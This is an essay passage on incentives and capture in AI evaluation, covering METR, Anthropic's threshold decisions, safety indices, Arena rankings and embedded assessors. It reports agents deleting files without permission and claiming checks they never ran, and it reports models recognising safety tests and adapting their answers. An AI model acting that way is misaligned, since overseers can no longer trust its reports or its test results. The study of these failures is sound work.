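METR had also tried to make the chart less of a contest. It didn't give each company its own colour, didn't publish a leaderboard and kept many of the tasks private. The staff member had considered publishing less often or making the benchmark worse, but found neither appealing at the time. Someone from a laboratory wrote in the same discussion that ordinary customers don't know or care about benchmark results. This person said that laboratories wanted models that could do long tasks and AI research, but not because of METR's benchmark.

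The timing supports METR's side. The chart appeared in March 2025, so it can't have caused the trend it describes, which began in 2019, or the acceleration in Epoch AI's index in early 2024. But Roose reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's time horizons, and the signs the staff member listed would appear only if the chart had a large effect on laboratories. The chart could influence investors without producing any of those signs.

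The balance then depends mostly on what governments and the public do with the information. If the chart increases the chance of laws that slow or supervise AI development, a small increase in investment could be worth accepting. If governments and the public ignore the chart, its main users will have been investors and laboratories. Nobody has measured either effect, so "highly net positive" and the essay's opposite verdict are both judgements.

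### When a laboratory wants a low score

Laboratories also have a reason to want some scores to be low. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions the developer will take if a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protection against theft and misuse at each higher level. *Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* describes a further duty to address risks from a model's own behaviour, which begins once a model passes a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote the report as practice before that duty applied.

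These duties take money and time, and they apply in full once a model reaches a set level of capability, so a laboratory just below that threshold avoids them entirely. The easiest way to stay below it is to measure capability less well, since that doesn't make the product worse. Testers might give the model poor tools, stop after a few attempts or ask a question vague enough to allow a convenient answer. By using different tests, the laboratory can then advertise high scores in its product announcement and report reassuring ones in its risk assessment.

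Some decisions have gone against this incentive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them to prevent help with chemical or biological weapons, but it couldn't rule that out. However, those safeguards were ready to use. The threshold for AI that can do AI research has been harder to apply, because a model that crosses it is the one a laboratory most wants to use.

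### How Anthropic judged its threshold for AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, it had to argue that the model couldn't readily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had passed most of the tests designed to settle such questions, so the tests could no longer settle them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* gives the example of a task in which Opus 4.6, with experimental software around it, achieved a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

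According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the job and the model better than almost any outsider, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for making such decisions had broken down, though he thought every other laboratory's system was worse. Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, accepting some of the extra work without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

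By August the question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the company's new risk report, which said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products and internal systems, and that this had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic had also replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more specific ones. Specific wording leaves less room for a lenient reading, but a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it can also move the threshold.

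METR read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

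No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it sounded more definite than the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

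In both decisions the evidence was uncertain, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. This is consistent with the incentive, but two decisions are very little evidence, and honest researchers could have reached the same answers. Anthropic also gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't repeat METR's check. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers speed up.

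## Would a dominant safety score give better incentives?

If a popular capability score draws effort away from safety, a popular safety score might draw some of it back. Customers can find out whether a model writes good code by using it, but they can't easily find out whether its developer protects it from theft or has checked that it won't help a fraudster, so a company that does this work well earns little from it. A trusted comparison could change that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". AILuminate and Arena's Alignment Index grade models instead. AILuminate tests how chat models answer dangerous prompts, and the Alignment Index tracks how models behave while they carry out tasks for users.

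### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first index in November 2024. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, chosen partly by their rank on Arena's capability leaderboard, so a company usually has to build a strong model before the institute grades its safety.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They use company documents, safety benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

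| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F |
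| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The average gives being open about a product the same weight as existential safety, the domain that covers plans to keep control of AI systems that exceed human abilities. Few people would deliberately choose that weighting. A company can also earn credit for information sharing without making any model safer, by answering the institute's own survey or by endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence.

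The letter grades are imprecise. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If one expert had raised its grade by a full letter in one domain, its average would have risen by at least 0.024, probably enough for a C+. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

The evidence behind the index is a more serious weakness. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. The index also leaves out what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It therefore doesn't directly reward one of the safety measures that competition over capability is most likely to reduce.

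### More disclosure, weaker promises

So far, companies have responded to the index most clearly by disclosing information. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called five leading companies' participation in the survey a "win for transparency". Five answered again in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of theirs.

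Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework. It may have done so in response to the index, but five companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The threat of fines under those laws is a simpler explanation than a D grade on the index.

New protection is harder to find. Panel experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising it. The Future of Life Institute found that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes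 that the voluntary safety system may be eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

The promises these companies weakened were probably worth more than the documents they published. Reputational pressure did not stop the companies from weakening them, and they lost little by doing so. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Four other companies' grades fell, but the institute had also added indicators on military use and past incidents, so those companies had not necessarily become less careful.

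### Twelve thousand secret prompts

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. It measures something narrower than the index does, and does so more consistently. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of them, while MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test to limit contamination.

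A group of specially trained language models then flags the answers that break the rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on a system's share of bad answers. Most of the grades are relative to two openly available models. A system gets Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many bad answers as these reference models, and Excellent if it gives fewer than one bad answer in a thousand. If the reference models failed on 2 per cent of prompts, a system that failed on 0.9 per cent would get Very Good while giving nine bad answers to every thousand dangerous prompts.

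A model that refused every request would get a grade of Excellent. Developers compete on usefulness, so none would sell such a model, but a developer could still game the score by making a model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

The official test also uses ordinary prompts rather than jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models with good AILuminate grades in normal use all did worse under attack. MLCommons has released a draft benchmark that measures how far a model's safety drops under hostile prompts, which is useful to a buyer who expects attacks. There is little public evidence that any laboratory has changed a model because of its grade on either test.

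### Arena's two safety rankings

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people asked agents to do real work. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's latest funding, lists three kinds of failure that the index covers: taking an action the user didn't ask for, attributing a statement to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when the agent hasn't. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never made.

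Customers notice and dislike these failures, so laboratories already had a commercial reason to fix them. The index may speed up the fixes by counting the failures, but it will do less to encourage precautions that customers never see.

The sample is also too small to measure rare disasters well. It averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so if a model did something catastrophic once in 10,000 sessions, there would be only a 28 per cent chance of seeing it at all. Arena could collect far more data, since it recorded 128,244 agent sessions in a single week, but the sessions also have to be judged. Nobody can read that many closely, so an index on this scale almost certainly relies on automatic judges. In September Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do, which is the bias Hardt warned of.

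Arena published a separate ranking for deliberate misuse on 3 December. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article in Chinese, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an offline environment, and other models judged whether they had helped.

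On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of attempts. The safest, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 per cent, and the least safe, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, in 44.2 per cent. A company choosing between these two would be very unlikely to discover this twelvefold difference by trying them out. This is the best evidence so far that buyers can learn something they need to know from a safety ranking, though Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way.

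The results depend on how persistent the user is. When Arena counted a request as successful if any of the five attempts worked, average compliance rose from 15 to 28.8 per cent, and M3.1 Flash's rose from 44.2 to 68.3 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, M3.1 Flash's rate would have reached 95 per cent, so it must reliably refuse some requests and repeatedly comply with others. The higher figure is the better guide to misuse because a criminal can ask five times.

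One of Arena's findings also suggests how a developer could improve its rank without improving its model. Models that used a tool straight away complied 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for those that first replied in words. A developer might therefore train a model to write a sentence before it acts. That could help if the pause gives the model a chance to consider the request. But models may reply in words mainly when they are already going to refuse, in which case adding a sentence would not make them safer. In 29.5 per cent of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action.

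Arena is still better known for ranking models by ability. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions in late November. The recommendations at the top of its page are about performance and price, and readers have to select the alignment ranking from a menu. Both safety rankings are too recent for anyone to know whether laboratories will respond to them.

### Safer, or just more capable?

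Arena found that alignment improves with each generation, but this may be because more capable models make fewer mistakes of every kind. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of language models a capability score, which was a weighted average of results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the weights chosen to best capture the differences between models. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

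Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Other benchmarks correlated negatively. The correlation was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a model can deceive and harm others to get ahead, so more capable models tended to behave worse. It was nearly −0.9 for WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons and on which a safe model should do badly.

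Ren and colleagues concluded that a laboratory could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. They wanted safety researchers to focus on benchmarks that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability gives a poor incentive, because a laboratory can raise its score by improving capability, which it was going to do anyway. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that knows more can avoid more falsehoods. But rewarding the score could even reduce safety effort. In the earlier model of a laboratory's effort, where capability and safety compete, this would happen if more than two thirds of the reward from the score went to capability.

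The weak correlations in *Safety, or Just Capability?* suggest that newer tests of behaviour are less vulnerable. *Safetywashing* is still a good reason to check each new safety score against capability, but its figures describe 2024 benchmarks and models.

Test recognition is a newer problem that gets worse as models improve. OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A safety score can then rise because models behave better or because they recognise more tests, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Capability scores suffer less from this, since a model can't solve a programming problem just by recognising that it is in a test. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in some of its own experiments and could not rule out subtler forms in the rest. The Alignment Index has an advantage here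 because its sessions come from people doing real work.

### What happened when investors rated good behaviour

Other companies faced competing scores for responsibility before AI companies did. For years, investors have bought ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings from Moody's and S&P. At the average correlation, one agency's ratings explain less than a third of the variation in another's.

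The researchers sorted 709 indicators into common categories and estimated how each agency combined them, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts. Scope, meaning which subjects an agency covers, accounted for 38 per cent. For example, one agency might count a company's political lobbying and another might ignore it. Measurement, meaning the evidence an agency uses to judge a subject, accounted for 56 per cent. To assess how a company treats its workers, one agency might look at staff turnover and another at lawsuits. The weights given to each subject accounted for only 6 per cent, so agreeing on them would have done little to reduce the disagreement.

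Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which an agency that viewed a company favorably in one category tended to score it higher in others. The AI Safety Index may have the same weakness, since its experts know which company they are grading. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, which could mean that it is better at nearly everything or that a good reputation in one area raises its grades in the rest.

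Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters gives companies mixed signals about which improvements investors will reward, so they may invest too little in any of them. AI safety ratings already disagree. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In October, Arena placed xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on its Alignment Index. Both could be right, because the institute grades a company's precautions and Arena assesses an agent's everyday conduct. But xAI can advertise the good result and ignore the bad one, as a bond issuer could with its ratings.

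A single dominant score would end this confusion, and ESG ratings offer some evidence about what would follow. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, Berg, Florian Heeb and Kölbel found that only MSCI's ratings explained which shares American ESG funds held. When MSCI downgraded a company, these funds sold its shares over the next two years, and its share price suffered. Yet companies responded to rating changes by adjusting only their governance practices, such as rules for the board, which usually cost much less to change than a factory. The researchers found no significant effect on how much companies invested in buildings and equipment.

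An older study, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), is more encouraging. It found that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected companies that could improve cheaply to respond most. American factories have to report such emissions to the government, so a company that wanted to look cleaner had a public number to lower.

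Arena's count of dangerous requests is the closest thing in AI to those emissions figures, because it measures what models did rather than what their developers promised. A lab that wanted to lead such a ranking would have good reason to make its agents refuse to help with fraud, but no new reason to protect its models from theft or delay a release for testing, unless someone found a way to grade those too.

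## Who has influence over the organisations that measure AI?

xAI, whose Grok 4.7 did well on Arena's Alignment Index, is also one of the laboratories that Arena works with to improve their models. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but a reader of the ranking would want to know it. A laboratory can gain influence over an evaluator, an organisation that measures models it doesn't develop, in at least four ways. It can pay the evaluator, decide what the evaluator gets to see, hire its staff, or control what it publishes.

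Such influence becomes capture when it skews a measure in favour of the companies being measured. Capture is much harder to document than influence, because a lenient judgement can look like an honest one. Lawyers collected five million documents to establish who had altered the World Bank's Doing Business data. Nobody is known to have searched an AI evaluator's files like that, so the public record mostly shows where capture could happen and seldom shows whether it has happened.

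### Arena's customers

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. When its founders announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company, they promised that the leaderboard would never favour or penalise any provider. That September they launched AI Evaluations, which sells laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to their models. In January 2026 the company announced $150 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate) of more than $30 million (LMArena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

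LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations, but didn't say what each pays. According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use and the income doesn't recur automatically. A laboratory that disliked its rank could presumably spend less the next month. The arrangement resembles the issuer-pays model in credit ratings, although Arena's customers pay for analysis, not for the rank.

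Arena defends its neutrality by saying that the public decides the ranking. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, so a customer can't buy their votes, and Arena publishes its statistical method. Arena also has a reputation to protect. The company is worth $3.1 billion, and if exposure would wipe that out, selling a higher rank for $10 million would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.3%.

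These are good arguments against outright corruption, but weaker ones against customers influencing small decisions about the rules. Arena's staff decide how often each model appears, which votes to discard and how many unreleased versions a developer can test in private. Any of these decisions could favour large customers without anyone faking a vote. But the advantages that Singh and colleagues found for large laboratories date from before May 2025, when Arena had no product to sell, so customers' payments can't have caused them. Since sales began, Arena has tightened some of its rules but has not capped the number of private variants or published every private result, the two changes its customers would probably have liked least. Arena might have made the same choices without paying customers if it found private testing useful.

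Some of Arena's investors also own shares in the companies it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Since these companies are rivals, it isn't obvious which of them Arena's investors as a group would want ranked higher.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. For the first six weeks, Epoch AI had not publicly disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

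Complaints on LessWrong brought out the details in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI's contract had forbidden it to disclose the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that a laboratory was providing money, and it had not named OpenAI.

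OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions, and all the answers except those to about 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it trained on them. But a laboratory can gain from a benchmark without training on it, by using the questions to choose between versions of a model, much as developers can on Arena.

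In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released o3 model, which scored about 10 per cent. The drop from 25 per cent has several innocent explanations: OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, it may have let the earlier version compute for longer on each problem, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Still, a reader in December who knew about the funding and the access could have asked for an independent test before believing OpenAI's score. The funding may have done more good than harm, since hiring dozens of mathematicians is expensive and the benchmark might otherwise have been much smaller, but keeping the arrangement secret had no such benefit for anyone who relied on the score.

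### What METR needs from the laboratories

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, since it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at frontier laboratories. But it does use what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts their value in the millions of dollars and argues that an evaluator that accepts them isn't financially independent. Gyges also objects that some of METR's funding came through organisations backed by Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. As part of that objection, Gyges suggests that a $10 million grant through the research organisation RAND was meant for METR all along, but admits this is a guess.

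Donations could replace the free tokens, at least for models on public sale, but they cannot secure access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to 15 of its reports on particular models or groups of models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. The outside tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 included METR's time horizon, so even METR's best-known number depends partly on laboratories' cooperation.

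METR has described how this dependence affects its work. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. None of the companies could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR offered this option partly because its work relies on strong relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

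METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator should leave out claims that it can't defend. The missing comparisons between companies are a greater loss. The AI Safety Index tries to create reputational pressure, which only works if outsiders can see which company does worse. METR has better information than the index's panel, but it had a reason not to tell outsiders.

METR has been willing to criticise a partner. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. This counts against the idea that METR gives its approval in return for free tokens, though it can't show what METR would have written if it had needed nothing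 from Anthropic.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

In autumn 2026 both leading laboratories began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), because it can't simply publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR's team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

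The table compares two of the new agreements with an older one, under which METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report.

| | METR's misalignment review, on the older terms | METR at Anthropic, on the October terms | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Employee-like access to internal tools | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and records |
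| Veto | Anthropic could stop publication | None | None over the whole report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any part of the review | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything in the older review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but altered no conclusions. Giving up the veto was still a real concession, because under the old terms readers could see only reviews that Anthropic had chosen not to block.

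OpenAI can also ask the four groups to delay publication. The ban on results about internal-only models seems more serious, because a laboratory's strongest models are often unreleased, and the public knows least about them. If Transluce found that only an internal model deceived its testers, it couldn't publish that result, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes these terms and says that the group takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

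OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

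A dispute about scope followed within three weeks. Apollo had announced that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment in training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public. This allowed Apollo to warn outsiders early, but didn't secure the access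 it had expected.

Anthropic's arrangement appears to be the more generous of the two, but it is also voluntary. The company likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that examiners work for the government and are backed by its powers, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR. METR also has only about 35 employees, to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check, since METR can tell the public things that Anthropic hasn't.

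### The redacted report on Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, was the first big test of who controls publication. Anthropic had supplied internal records, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but it redacted most of the best evidence before the assessment came out.

Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. They estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

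The redactions matter because the evidence METR could publish is consistent with very different rates of progress. Brinsa reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's staff settled on "about twice" partly because of information they saw but can't share. They acknowledged that readers have to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal".

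Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were justified because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. There is a serious safety argument for not speeding up rivals, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Brinsa complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence for it.

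However, Anthropic couldn't remove the verdict, and METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even in this form, the assessment caused concern in the field about how close laboratories are to AI that builds its own successors, and NPR reports that calls for new regulation followed. METR probably wouldn't have published it if its only aim were to protect Anthropic's reputation.

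### People who work on both sides

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at an AI laboratory or an evaluator. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which sells training environments to laboratories. In a note that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff.

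An evaluator who hopes for a job at a laboratory may go easy on it. There seems to be no study of whether this happens in AI, and the evidence from finance is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated had inflated its ratings before they left. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. An analyst can please a future employer by giving it a better rating, whereas a trial lawyer shows skill by winning cases. AI evaluators could face either incentive, because a laboratory might want to hire someone who found a flaw its own staff had missed, or might prefer someone who had never embarrassed it.

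Contact between laboratories and evaluators also depends on what laboratories let their employees say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them had come from evaluators. In 2025 Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts of the dispute.

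OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

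Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company may reasonably punish a leak to an outside organisation, even one it works with. But whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who wants to warn an assessor about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved METR, and may decide to keep quiet. Apollo's agreement, announced the following month, doesn't make such warnings easier. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

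### A small field with a borrowed vocabulary

A few institutions have long supplied the tests that other researchers use. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that datasets created by just 12 institutions, mostly elite universities and large technology companies, accounted for more than half of the dataset uses recorded on Papers with Code, a site that tracked machine-learning results. Researchers also tended to concentrate on fewer datasets over time. This is partly for a harmless reason, since a shared test is more useful than many private ones, but the concentration gives those who design the popular tests a lot of influence over what counts as progress.

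Evaluation of frontier models looks similarly concentrated. METR publishes the time horizon, has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and has run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with governments. The British AI Security Institute is a partner and helps to fund METR, and the European AI Office has contracted METR to advise it on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If laboratories did influence METR's judgement, governments that wanted a second opinion might have only advisers who had learned from METR.

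Companies gain from this scarcity in another way, according to *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026). Following the American standards agency NIST, the paper defines a technical standard as an agreed way of doing something that experts in the subject have developed and a recognised body has usually approved. AI evaluations often meet none of these conditions. A company can write its own test of fairness or child safety, run it on its own model and advertise the result. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies make such tests look like the product of expert consensus by describing them in the language of standards. Decisions about what is safe enough then pass from regulators, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection, to people whose expertise is in AI. Governments use the same language. In June 2025 the United States renamed its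 AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put evaluations at the centre of its work.

Abdu and Jacobs's argument fits a company's tests of its own models better than it fits METR, which can at least reach conclusions that a laboratory dislikes. A recognised body isn't necessarily independent either, since a bankers' trade association ran LIBOR. But comparing METR's team to bank examiners has much the effect that Abdu and Jacobs describe, because it lends a voluntary arrangement the authority of a legal one. What counts as a standard is also disputed. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments don't have any standards yet, while Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

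## How can the designers of a metric guard against gaming and capture?

Nobody has run an experiment on who should choose and pay AI evaluators. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as bond issuers choose and pay credit rating agencies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

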